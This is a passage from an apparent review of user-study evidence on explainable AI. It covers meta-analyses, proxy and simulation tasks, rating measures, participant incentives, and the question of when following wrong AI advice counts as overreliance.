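Standard questionnaires reduce the problem but don't remove it. They include the NASA-TLX for workload, the System Usability Scale for ease of use, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and a questionnaire on trust in automation. Studies that use the same scale are much safer to combine than studies that only share a word in their titles. If researchers reported the correlations between their measures, an analyst could also check whether two scales with different names measure nearly the same thing.

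*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that Rong and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results of user studies mainly to differences in evaluation methods. These differences plausibly explain some of the inconsistency, but not all of it, because the accuracy experiments that Haag pooled share a fairly strict outcome measure and their results still disagree.

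#### When persuasion counts as success

What counts as a good result can also depend on the system's purpose. Many user studies concern recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Reinhard and colleagues report that researchers in this area often study how persuasive an explanation is and treat consumption or purchases as performance. By that measure, an explanation works if it leads more people to watch the suggested film. In medicine, an explanation that makes people more likely to accept advice is harmful when the advice is wrong.

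This helps reconcile two reviews that seem to conflict. Reinhard and colleagues write that explanations were effective in getting people to accept AI advice in most experiments, though they give no count. Raees and Papangelis found no consistent improvement in appropriate reliance, but their criteria ruled out experiments that measured only total acceptance. Both findings can be true if explanations make people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect.

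### How the mix of studies shapes an average

A group that researchers rarely study has little influence on a pooled result, even if explanations affect it strongly. For two groups, the average is

$$\bar{g}=(1-w)\,g_L+w\,g_E$$

where g_L and g_E are the effects on laypeople and experts, and w is the share of the weight that comes from experiments with experts.

Suppose explanations have no effect on laypeople's scores but raise experts' scores by half a standard deviation. Suppose also that 23 of 100 experiments recruit experts, the same proportion as in the user studies Nauta and colleagues read. Experts are hard to recruit, so these 23 experiments have 20 people per group, while the others have 100 per group.

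| Way of averaging | Experts' share of the weight | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every experiment counts equally | 23% | 0.12 |
| Random-effects model | 12% | 0.06 |
| Fixed-effect model | 6% | 0.03 |

A reader of the random-effects result would conclude that explanations have almost no effect, which is wrong for every expert in the example. The spread of the results would not give the difference away. The true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, which is close to what Haag's results imply. (This is not an explanation of Haag's own average, since far fewer than 23% of his studies used experts.)

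Separate averages for experts and laypeople would show the difference if there were enough studies of both. The interval for experts would run from about 0.37 to 0.63 with 23 expert experiments, but from 0.06 to 0.94 with only two. The wider interval excludes zero, but the benefit could still be trivial or very large.

The same is true of any domain or explanation type that appears in only a few studies. Rarely measured outcomes are a bigger problem, because they do not enter the average at all. Only seven of the 107 experiments measured whether people recognise wrong advice. A meta-analysis of trust ratings could include hundreds of experiments and still contain no information about this.

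### Which AI systems the evidence covers

The pooled evidence is also fairly old by the standards of AI research. The table gives the latest date that each analysis covers.

| Analysis | Main subject | Coverage ends |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Accuracy | February 2022 |
| Yu | Trust | April 2023 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Synergy | June 2023 |
| Atf and Lewis | Trust | 2024 |
| Reinhard and colleagues | Experiments on explanations | May 2025 |
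| Abramson and colleagues | Trust | June 2025 |

None of these covers work published since June 2025. The experiments are often older than their publication dates suggest, because studies take time to run and publish.

Most of the pooled studies are about classifiers, usually explained with feature attribution. Reinhard and colleagues conclude that earlier research has mainly examined decision-support and recommender systems and lacks work on generative AI and on agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. They cite a few experiments from 2025 but do not count how many of the 107 used a language model. The clearest count comes from the review of trust by Abramson and colleagues, which includes ten studies of conversational AI, though some of these may not have tested explanations.

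Researchers have good reason to run new experiments before applying the older averages to language models. A classifier gives one label, which a person either follows or rejects, but a language model's answer may contain eight correct statements and two false ones. If someone accepts six of the correct statements and one of the false ones, a single yes-or-no measure cannot describe their reliance on the answer. An experimenter would have to score each statement separately or judge the quality of the final work.

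Participants can also question a chatbot about its reasons and get a new explanation each time. Two people in the same condition may therefore read quite different explanations, which makes it harder to say what the experiment tested. Asking questions could help people by letting them address the exact point they doubt, or it could give the system more chances to persuade them.

It is not obvious what to explain about AI agents. Reinhard and colleagues imagine a radiologist who works with several of them. One agent highlights a suspicious area, and another describes what would have made it look harmless. The radiologist might want to know why one agent flagged the area, why the agents disagree or how the system reached its overall conclusion. An experiment could vary each explanation separately, but existing studies of classifiers do not estimate which would help her.

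## Tasks and ratings that stand in for decisions

Many user studies never ask participants to make the decision that the AI is meant to support. Some use a proxy task instead, most often predicting the AI's output. Others ask people to rate how well they understand the system or how helpful they find its explanations. Researchers often assume that explanations that score well on these measures will also help people make decisions. Only a few experiments have tested this assumption, and they give it little support.

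### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations of explanations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | An automated score | Counting how many features an explanation uses |
| Human-grounded | Usually laypeople | A simplified task | Predicting the AI's output |
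| Application-grounded | Intended users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnosing patients |

They recommend matching the level of evaluation to the claim. Someone who claims a system helps doctors should test it with doctors making diagnoses, and compare its explanations with ones people have written. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people grasp best under time pressure. Automated scores suit immature methods, or types of model that have already passed tests with people. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing models, reports that researchers rarely run studies at the top level because they take a long time and apply to a single use.

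The cheaper levels are useful only if their results predict results at the top level. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat this as an open problem. They propose a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in each cell. Researchers could use it to learn what makes tasks alike. They admit the table would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

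The middle level covers two simplifications. Researchers can make the problem easier but keep the decision, as when laypeople judge hotel reviews with an AI's help. They can also ask participants to predict what the AI will say instead of finding the right answer. This is more drastic because it changes what counts as a correct answer. Most experiments in the meta-analyses of accuracy only make the problem easier.

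### What simulation tests measure

In forward simulation, a participant sees an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts the AI's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the output and an explanation, and works out how changing the input would change the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking people to find a change that produces a different output, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) does this. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead edited the inputs and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale.

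In both tests, the right answer is whatever the AI outputs, even when the AI is wrong. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) separates understanding how a model decides from understanding where it makes mistakes, and simulation tests measure only the first. Someone who could predict every output of a classifier that is right 80% of the time would score 100% on a simulation test. But if she knew nothing else about the task, she could not tell which 20% of the outputs were wrong, and her decisions would be no better than the classifier's.

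Being able to predict an AI's output also has no direct value to someone who can already see that output. This ability can help only indirectly, for example when a person who knows how the AI reaches its answers notices that its reasoning does not fit the case.

Simulation tests can fail even as measures of understanding. Many explanations give away the output that participants are asked to predict. LIME, a common feature attribution method, shows a predicted probability, so participants can read the output from it. If the AI is usually right, participants can also score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the explanation.

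Hase and Bansal designed their tests to avoid both problems. In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The model was right on half of the test cases, so a student who always gave the true answer would score only 50%.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on movie reviews and income profiles, with 32 students who completed 39 tests. LIME raised accuracy on the income profiles by 11 points (2 to 20). Showing a similar case from the training data raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points (1 to 18). Only these two of the 20 averages were significant, and about one would be significant by chance if no method worked. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so studying the same examples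 twice could account for part of any gain, though Hase and Bansal attribute all of it to the explanations.

### The same explanations on two tasks

The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues are the best-known test of whether a proxy task gives the same results as a real decision. They used the food photographs from the decision task described earlier, with two types of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw one type for 12 photographs and the other for the remaining 12, in random order.

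In the proxy task, people saw a photograph of a plate of food, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted whether the AI would say the fat content exceeded a threshold. In the decision task, a separate group saw the AI's answer and an explanation, but not the true fat content, and decided for themselves whether it exceeded the threshold.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
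| **Proxy task (183 people)** | | |
| AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| The same, when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task (65 people with explanations)** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
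| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar plates, while people who made the decisions favored the one that listed ingredients on both measures. Each difference in trust is small, but the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The published test statistics imply that the gap in trust between the two AIs shifted by 0.39 points from one task to the other, with an interval of about 0.16 to 0.62.

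The accuracy results did not reverse between tasks. The two types tied on the proxy task, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly on the decision task. If the AI was also wrong on a quarter of the photographs in the decision task, overall accuracy there was about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. The types differed clearly only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people were 15 percentage points more accurate with similar plates (about 4 to 26), although they had less trust in the AI that showed similar plates.

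Which type is better therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, the ingredient lists would be better once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. That threshold is very rough, because the lists' three-point advantage when the AI is right could be due to chance.

#### Why the ratings might have changed

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two tasks require different amounts of attention. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they may have favoured the type of explanation that took less effort. In the decision task, they could skip a demanding explanation and accept the AI's answer, and a longer chain of reasoning may have made the AI seem more competent. This is plausible, but the researchers report no ratings of mental demand for the decision task, so they could not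 check it.

They also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people did in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations. This is weak evidence of a preference, since a group with none would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. These participants also agreed with wrong advice more often when they saw similar plates, the opposite of the result in the online experiment.

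#### What the study establishes

The study is good evidence that people's ratings of two explanation types can depend on the task they have just done. It also shows that people can prefer the type that leaves them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and report the same significant results, but do not give the numbers.

The study is weaker evidence for its broader claim that results on proxy tasks don't predict results on decisions. The proxy task correctly predicted that the two explanation types would tie in overall accuracy. Participants in the proxy task also preferred the type that later helped people reject wrong advice, while participants in the decision task preferred the other. A researcher relying on the proxy-task ratings would therefore have chosen the better type for catching the AI's mistakes.

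The proxy test may also have been too crude to reveal a difference in understanding. The AI was right on 18 of the 24 photographs, and participants could see the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would answer correctly, but they averaged 64%. Hase and Bansal removed this weakness by making the model wrong in half the cases.

The two experiments differed in other ways besides the question participants answered. Participants in the decision task earned $5 instead of $2, did not see the true fat content and read slightly different explanations. Any of these differences could have influenced the ratings.

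One task domain is not enough to estimate how often proxy tasks mislead. The participants were laypeople judging a familiar subject with a simulated AI. With only two explanation types, two unrelated measures would rank them in opposite orders half the time by chance. Estimating how well proxy results predict decisions would take many explanation types and many tasks, as in the table that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose.

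### Do simulation scores predict decisions?

Larger experiments had similar results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The models behaved identically but differed in how many input features they used and whether people could see how they worked. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But the researchers found no improvement in how closely people followed the model when following it was beneficial, and people who saw its workings were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes.

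The same changes to the display improved simulation but not decisions, which is more direct evidence than the food study gives that better simulation need not lead to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people had too much information to take in. But participants saw a whole model, and an explanation of a single prediction is usually much shorter.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that simulation is a minimal requirement, because explanations that can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That seems right for explanations meant to work by teaching people how the AI reasons, but explanations can also help in other ways. In the circuit-board experiment by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps showed factory workers where to look for a defect, which is useful even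 to someone who could never predict the AI's quality score. A simulation test might have rejected these heatmaps, although they are among the most effective explanations in this literature.

Baer and colleagues also tested whether an automated score at the lowest level predicts understanding at the middle one. They showed 200 people curves that an AI supposedly sorted into two classes by whether a particular section contained a peak or a valley. The researchers marked this section with a heatmap, varying its position so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right area. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's output for 20 more.

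Participants correctly predicted an average of 69% of the outputs with fully correct heatmaps and 62.5% with heatmaps that were 85% correct, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two groups averaged 54% and 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So a large loss of correctness matters, but a better automated score does not guarantee better understanding. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the outputs.

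A high simulation score also doesn't prove that someone has understood the rule. Of those 23 people, only 12 could name it, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, so the written answers are also an imperfect check.

### Do ratings predict performance?

Ratings are even easier to collect than simulation scores, but there is only weak evidence that they reflect performance. In the heatmap study, people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their simulation accuracy at no more than 0.24 on average. Among people whose heatmaps were only 70% correct, about 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did little better than guessing. With fully correct heatmaps, the correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings may be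 least informative where researchers need them most, because they were only weakly related to accuracy among people who had not understood the AI.

Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. A combination of several methods was among the highest rated, but it did not clearly help students predict the model's outputs. For movie reviews, a one-point higher rating was associated with an estimated change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but they noted that this does not rule out a link. Over a four-point difference in ratings, the interval would run from roughly 12 points worse to 21 points better, so a strong relationship is still possible.

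Both studies compare ratings with simulation accuracy, which is itself a stand-in for decisions. A few others compare ratings with decisions. Schemmer and colleagues report that in an experiment by Liu and colleagues about criminal defendants, people rated interactive explanations as more useful than static ones but did not perform better with them. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance performed worse. They also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that misleading explanations increased trust in a biased model almost tenfold compared with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

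These examples are not a systematic sample, and researchers may cite mismatches more often than matches because mismatches are more surprising. But the examples show that ratings can fail badly, which is enough reason not to use ratings as the only measure. Ratings are useful for other questions, such as whether people will bother to read an explanation.

### The case for proxy tasks

Proxy tasks are usually defended as cheaper. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow the development of new methods. At the advertised rates, their proxy task cost about $400 for 200 recruits and their decision task $565 for 113. These figures suggest that the saving depends on who takes part, since replacing doctors with laypeople saves far more than replacing a decision with a prediction.

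A better argument for proxy tasks is that they isolate understanding. A person's decisions also depend on what she already knows, how much she trusts the AI and how hard she tries, so an explanation could teach her a lot about the model without improving her decision score. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) defends simulation as one of the few human evaluations that test whether people understand a model and not just which explanation they prefer. Baer and colleagues similarly chose abstract curves so that participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject.

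Researchers can sometimes get this control while still having people make decisions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) warns that experiments in real settings may mostly measure the experts' experience, and that researchers lose control over how well the AI performs. Its solution is an invented assembly-line game in which people make decisions with an AI's advice but need no expertise. The researcher can set how often the AI is wrong and how hard its mistakes are to predict.

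The case for simulation is strongest when the actual job is to predict what the AI will do. An auditor may need to know whether a lending model would reject the same applicant at a different address. A developer may need to find the inputs on which a system will fail. Neither is using the AI's advice to decide a case, so a test of decision accuracy would measure the wrong thing.

An auditor with access to the model can run it on a changed application and see the result, so explanations help her most when there are too many possible inputs to try. Doshi-Velez and Kim make this point about safety, where nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A realistic test would limit how many times auditors can run the model and compare how many real faults they find with and without explanations. Language models also accept far more inputs than anyone could try, and *Not All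 Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to evaluate their explanations, including the reasons models write for their own answers.

### How the meta-analyses treat proxy tasks

The two meta-analyses of accuracy separate simulation tasks from decision tasks. Haag excluded the 15 simulation reports to make the remaining studies more comparable. Schemmer and colleagues included only the decision task from the food study.

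This was the right choice, because mixing the two outcomes could change the result substantially. Suppose explanations in the 15 excluded reports raised simulation accuracy by 0.5 standard deviations on average. If every report counted equally, adding them to the 23 reports behind Haag's comparison with AI-only groups would raise the average from 0.09 to about 0.25, even though the effect on decisions would be unchanged.

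Forward simulation tests also use different comparison groups from decision studies. The AI's prediction is the correct answer in these tests, so researchers have to hide it and cannot include an AI-only group. The natural comparison is with people who see only the input. Effects measured against that group mean something different from effects in decision studies, even if researchers calculate both with the same formula.

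Written summaries are less careful than the calculations. In their account of earlier work, Schemmer and colleagues contrast the toxicity experiment, where highlighting did not help people classify comments, with Hase and Bansal's simulation tests, where some explanations helped people predict a classifier's output. They treat the contrast as part of an ambiguous picture, though they acknowledge that researchers had different goals. The two results don't conflict, because an explanation can help people predict a classifier's output without helping them judge a comment.

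Schemmer and colleagues leave out the proxy task, but they also lose part of the decision task's result because they enter the similar plates and the ingredient lists as a single row. The pooled data therefore omit the 15-point difference between the two when the AI was wrong. A separate meta-analysis of simulation studies would use the excluded reports. If it also recorded decision accuracy wherever the same explanations had been tested both ways, it could estimate how well simulation results predict decision accuracy.

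## Stakes, payment and incentives

In most experiments on explanations, even when participants make the decision themselves, it doesn't determine whether a real patient is treated or a real defendant is jailed, and participants often earn the same whether they are right or wrong. This matters because many explanations can help only people who make the effort to read them.

### What depends on the answer

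The phrase "high-stakes" can describe several different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | What a careless answer costs the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Real consequences for someone | A doctor treats a patient | Harm to the patient, and perhaps to her own career |
| Imagined consequences | A player decides whether a virtual mushroom is poisonous | Nothing outside the story |
| Money for correct answers | 50 cents for each maze solved | The bonus |
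| Flat fee | Four dollars for the whole session | Nothing, and it saves time |

An experiment can combine these, for example by paying a bonus for correct diagnoses of invented patients.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI, with or without explanations. Of these, 83 mention a base payment, 52 mention a bonus and eight don't mention payment. The review reports that 41 papers mention only a base payment, but its other totals imply 36, or 37% of the sample.

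Researchers offered a bonus in 52 papers, but it may have depended on correct answers in fewer of them, because some researchers pay a bonus for completing an extra survey and others award it partly by luck. Only 12 papers discuss how payment might have affected the results, and only five how the researchers explained the payment to participants. In one of the 97 papers, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, but everyone received it.

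Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, found a similar share of flat fees. Among 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 14 paid a flat fee, 16 did not and seven gave too little detail to tell. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because both samples appear to draw on the survey by Lai and colleagues.

Neither review reports how many studies had real consequences. Kaur and colleagues were unlikely to find many, because they excluded papers that recruited only employees or students. Crowdworkers can lose a bonus, but their answers seldom affect anyone else.

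### What a bonus is worth

Suppose that checking an explanation takes 20 seconds and raises the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points. With a bonus of 5 cents per correct answer, the check is worth

$$0.02\times 5\text{ cents}=0.1\text{ cents}$$

A participant who spent all their time checking explanations would earn an extra 18 cents an hour in bonuses. One study in the review by Kaur and colleagues paid $12 an hour, so the 20 seconds needed to check an explanation would be worth 6.7 cents. The bonus would have to be about $3.33 per correct answer to cover that time.

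Under a flat fee, participants earn nothing extra for checking the explanations, and the time it takes lowers their hourly pay. For example, if a session has 30 cases and the fee is $2.50, as in another study in the review, someone who ignores the explanations and spends 20 seconds on each case finishes in ten minutes and earns $15 an hour. Someone who spends another 20 seconds on each explanation earns $7.50 an hour.

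Other payment schemes change the amount less than one might expect. Some researchers pick one answer at random and pay $1 if it is correct. With 20 cases, each correct answer is worth 5 cents on average, the same as the small bonus. Others pay 5 cents for a correct answer and deduct 2 cents for a wrong one, which makes the check worth 0.14 cents. People may still respond more strongly to the deduction, because losses tend to matter more to them than gains of the same size.

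A bonus for passing a threshold gives some participants more reason to check explanations than others. One study paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of answers correct. On a test of 50 cases, a person with a 70% chance of getting each one right would pass about 78% of the time. Checking every explanation would raise the chance of passing to about 86%, which is worth 41 cents, or 0.8 cents per check. A person who already gets 85% right would pass almost every time, and so would gain almost nothing by checking.

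These calculations assume that participants care only about money and time. Many also enjoy the task, want to do well, or worry that researchers will reject careless work, so they may read explanations even when the bonus doesn't justify the time. But the calculations do show that the usual bonuses add very little to any other reasons for reading them.

### Misses and false alarms

Larger bonuses would not reproduce the stakes of a medical decision if they paid the same for every correct answer, because a doctor who misses a cancer usually does far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary test. Suppose that 10 of 100 scans show a disease, and that an explanation makes people more willing to report it.

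| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans found, of 10 | 7 | 9 |
| False alarms, of 90 | 8 | 15 |
| Correct answers | 89 | 84 |
| Pay at 5 cents per correct answer | $4.45 | $4.20 |
| Harm, if a miss counts 20 and a false alarm 1 | 68 | 35 |

The explanation halves the harm but lowers both accuracy and pay. A participant who wanted to earn as much as possible would learn to ignore it, and a meta-analysis of accuracy would record a negative effect.

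The costs of the two errors determine how likely a disease has to be before reporting it is the better choice:

$$p^{*}=\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

This threshold is 50% when participants earn the same pay for either kind of correct answer. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. So when a patient has a 10% chance of disease, the paid participant should answer "healthy", but the doctor should order the test.

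Researchers could give participants an allowance, then deduct 20 cents for a miss and 1 cent for a false alarm. This would reproduce how serious the two errors are relative to each other, but not how serious either one is in itself. According to Kaur and colleagues, most performance bonuses instead depend on overall accuracy.

The outcome measure also contains a ratio of this kind, even when nobody chose it. Balanced accuracy, which Senoner and colleagues used for circuit boards and chest X-rays, gives one missed defect or lesion the same weight as about six false alarms. That ratio reflects how much more common normal images were, about six times, and not how much a missed lesion harms a patient.

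### When a choice counts as an error

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can't call a choice flawed unless the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain may have decided well even if the day stays dry. Researchers should therefore compare the choice with the best response to the forecast, not the best response to the weather that followed.

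To find the best response, a participant needs to know the payoffs, meaning what each combination of answer and truth earns or costs. She needs the prior, which is how common each true answer is among the cases. She also needs the signal structure, meaning how often each piece of information she sees goes with each true answer. A perfectly rational person would combine the prior and the signal into a probability q for each possible truth θ, then choose the action a with the highest expected score S:

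$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\theta}q(\theta)\,S(a,\theta)$$

The prior alone can change the answer completely. Suppose an AI flags 90% of diseased patients and clears 90% of healthy ones.

| Share of patients with the disease | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 16% |

A participant who hears only that the AI is "90% accurate" can't tell which row applies to her. In the last row, she should reject every alarm if all correct answers earn the same, but accept every alarm if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Accepting every alarm would again give her an overreliance score of 100%, even though it is the best choice under those payoffs.

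Hullman and colleagues illustrate the missing signal structure with an imaginary experiment in which 500 people each decide whether to book 20 flights. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or turn down one that is on time. They all see the AI's prediction and its confidence, and some also see an explanation. Those who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

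The conclusion doesn't follow, because the participants don't know what the confidence score refers to. Suppose the AI is 80% confident in its prediction for each of 100 flights. It predicts that 80 will be on time and is right about 72, and it predicts that the other 20 will be late and is right about eight. It is correct for 80 of the 100 flights, so the score is accurate on average. But a flight that it predicts will be late has only a 40% chance of being late, so booking it is the better choice. If a participant takes the score at face value and turns down all 20 of these flights, the researchers would count her as overreliant on the 12 that are on time.

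When participants do have the necessary information, researchers can ask where their performance falls short. Participants may start from the wrong prior, misread the display, combine the information badly or choose the wrong action given what they believe. Hullman and colleagues add that people may also misunderstand the task, which is an alternative to each of these explanations.

All 39 studies in the review drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Twenty-five never gave enough, and four reported too little to tell. Only seven studies clearly used the same rule to pay participants as to judge their answers. A common problem was that researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

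This criticism does not apply to average effects on accuracy, such as Haag's estimate of 0.09. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show that one group did better than another even if nobody knew the payoffs, but they object to calling the worse group biased. Their criticism therefore applies to much of what researchers say about overreliance.

#### Objections

People outside the laboratory rarely know the payoffs and priors either. A doctor has no table of how often an alarm is right in her own clinic, so an experiment that provides one may describe a situation that never occurs. Hullman and colleagues reply that people have their own goals and beliefs in real life but don't bring them into an artificial task. If researchers leave out the payoffs and priors, they partly test whether participants happened to guess them. This argument is convincing for laypeople judging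 unfamiliar cases, but less so for experts, whose knowledge of disease prevalence is part of the skill under study.

Stating one clear set of values could also suppress real differences in what people care about. Hullman and colleagues respond that vague instructions produce differences too, which researchers should not mistake for differences in values. They accept studies that explore people's values, as long as the researchers don't grade the decisions.

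"Overreliance" can also mean only that someone followed wrong advice. A researcher can then report how often this happened without claiming that anyone reasoned badly, and a hospital can still use the measure to estimate how many of an AI's mistakes its staff will miss. The argument by Hullman and colleagues applies once the researcher blames the participant, which the word "overreliance" encourages.

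The framework also leaves out effort unless researchers include it in the payoffs. A participant who accepts an AI's answer to save 20 seconds scores lower under the formula above, even though this may be sensible if the answer is worth a penny.

Some researchers doubt that money changes what participants do, which would make better payment schemes useless. Hullman and colleagues point out that payment should be expected to have little effect when the displayed information adds little to a participant's expected earnings. They add that their argument is about what an experiment can establish, whether or not behaviour changes.

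The count of studies is less certain than the argument, because the two coders divided the papers between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. The problem in the flight example arises because confidence scores are usually accurate only on average over many different cases. If a score were accurate for every exact combination of flight details, and the AI always gave the same prediction for the same details, the score would already apply to that prediction.

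### A penny or fifty cents

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues directly tested whether payment affects reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. Their participants had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The explanation highlighted the AI's path, so a mistake appeared as a line crossing a wall.

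An experiment with 114 people used only hard mazes. Half the participants saw the AI's answer alone, and half also saw the highlighted path. Everyone earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People followed wrong answers less often when the bonus was higher, with a coefficient of 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). If the coefficients are on a log-odds scale, as they seem to be, the higher bonus cut the odds of following a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5, and the highlighted path cut them by a factor of about 12.

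At $12 an hour, people earn a penny every three seconds, so the one-cent bonus would justify a check of at most three seconds, even if the check guaranteed the right answer. The 50-cent bonus would justify a 20-second check that raised the chance of a correct answer by 14 percentage points or more. On a hard maze, looking for a line that crosses a wall could plausibly achieve this.

The experiment is good evidence that money can reduce overreliance, but each participant saw both bonuses, which made the contrast obvious. The difference might have been smaller if each participant had seen only one. The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit of an explanation depends on the payment, which is the most important question for the meta-analyses. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both the explanation and the payment but analysed them in separate models, and they report no test of whether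 one changed the effect of the other.

A further experiment measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. On mazes of medium difficulty, people valued the highlighted path about 19 credits (10 to 28) more than a written explanation, or roughly 2 cents per maze. Only 38 people made this comparison, but it suggests that even very small sums can reveal a preference for explanations that take less effort.

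Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment in which the amount at stake had no effect on laypeople's trust in a model, at least over the small range it tested. They say they can't tell when incentives matter, because the few experiments of this kind use different tasks and measure different things.

### Imaginary poison and imaginary patients

Researchers can raise the stakes of a task by describing a dangerous scenario, which costs less than paying large bonuses. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt, where they had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones with advice from an app that classified photographs. In half of the conditions, assigned at random, the app also explained its advice by highlighting areas of the image and showing similar examples. People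 who saw explanations made better decisions, and their trust was more appropriate. Teaching people how the AI worked made no detectable difference to their performance, and neither did knowledge of mushrooms or of AI.

The team then built an artificial forest at an Austrian media art festival, where 328 visitors played a similar game on tablets. Explanations again improved decisions but had no significant effect on trust (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*). A third experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, compared three types of explanation among 501 people. Showing similar examples generally improved decisions the most.

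These results are encouraging for explanations, and the forest setting makes it less likely that the benefit depends on people sitting alone at a computer. But they are weak evidence about the effect of risk, because nobody could eat a mushroom and the danger was the same for people with and without explanations. To learn whether the danger mattered, researchers would have to give some participants the same photographs with a harmless question, such as which family each mushroom belongs to.

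Vignette studies with professionals have a similar limit. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked each clinician to diagnose patients from written cases, including some with a standard AI and some with a deliberately biased one. The small gain of 1.5 points mentioned earlier comes from the cases with the standard AI. Clinicians may apply their usual care to an invented patient out of habit or professional pride, which crowdworkers have less reason to do. But they know that a wrong answer will hurt nobody, and they don't have other patients waiting.

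*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) covers five experiments on hiring with 1,403 students and human resources staff. Explanations did not offset the harm from wrong advice. Together with the small gain among clinicians, this suggests that a serious subject is not enough to make explanations work. Neither result shows what would happen if a real patient or applicant depended on the answer.

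### Field evidence

Very little evidence comes from decisions with real consequences. The circuit-board and X-ray experiments by Senoner and colleagues come close, because professionals did a realistic version of their own work. But the researchers already knew which boards were faulty and which X-rays showed lesions, so the participants' answers did not affect any product or patient.

*My advisor, her AI, and me*, a 2025 field experiment by Yang and colleagues, shows that researchers can study an AI's investment advice while real investors use it. But the experiment varied how the AI's role was presented to investors, not whether the AI explained its recommendations. Other field trials may exist, although Reinhard and colleagues found few among the experiments they reviewed.

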